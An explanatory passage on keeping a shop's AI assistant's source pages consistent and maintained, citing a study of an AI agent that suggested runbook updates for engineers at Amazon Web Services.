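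New pages can also contradict old ones. If the shop adds a page that gives trade customers 60 days to return goods but keeps a policy that gives "all customers" 30, the assistant may retrieve either. It would be safer to edit the policy to read "Customers have 30 days to return goods, or 60 days with a trade account." The software would then be unlikely to separate the rule from its exception, because both are in one sentence.

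Every page also needs upkeep. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a team at Amazon Web Services that keeps runbooks, which are instructions for dealing with faults. Over 17 weeks, an AI agent helped the team respond to 232 incidents. For the last 155 of these, which occurred in the final nine weeks, it also compared the runbooks with what the engineers had done and suggested changes. The documentation grew by a third over the 17 weeks, from about 61,000 words to 82,000, but most of that growth came before the agent began suggesting changes. The engineers had complained that the documentation was disorganised, and the number of headings per thousand words, a rough measure of order, barely changed.

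The suggestions did not always lead to updates. In two busy weeks with a total of 48 incidents, the team made only two updates. It also made few in some quiet weeks, so lack of time does not fully explain the low number. The researchers warn that runbooks could accumulate outdated advice over the years, because their agent suggests additions but does not look for text to remove. The shop could give every page an owner and a review date, and remove pages that nobody is willing to maintain.

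Some practices also work because people use their judgement. D'Antonio and Xie point out that a runbook cannot list every fault and remedy, so engineers have to decide some things for themselves. The shop's managers may likewise want to keep using their judgement about the 60 days. If they publish it as a rule, they might have to take back a heater that a customer had used on a building site for eight weeks, which they can now refuse to do.

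But keeping the practice secret is unfair to customers who don't know to ask. A plumber who trusts the assistant's answer is left with a heater that the manager would have let a friend return. The shop can avoid this and keep its discretion by documenting who decides: "Managers may accept returns from trade customers after 30 days. Ask the trade desk before bringing the goods in."
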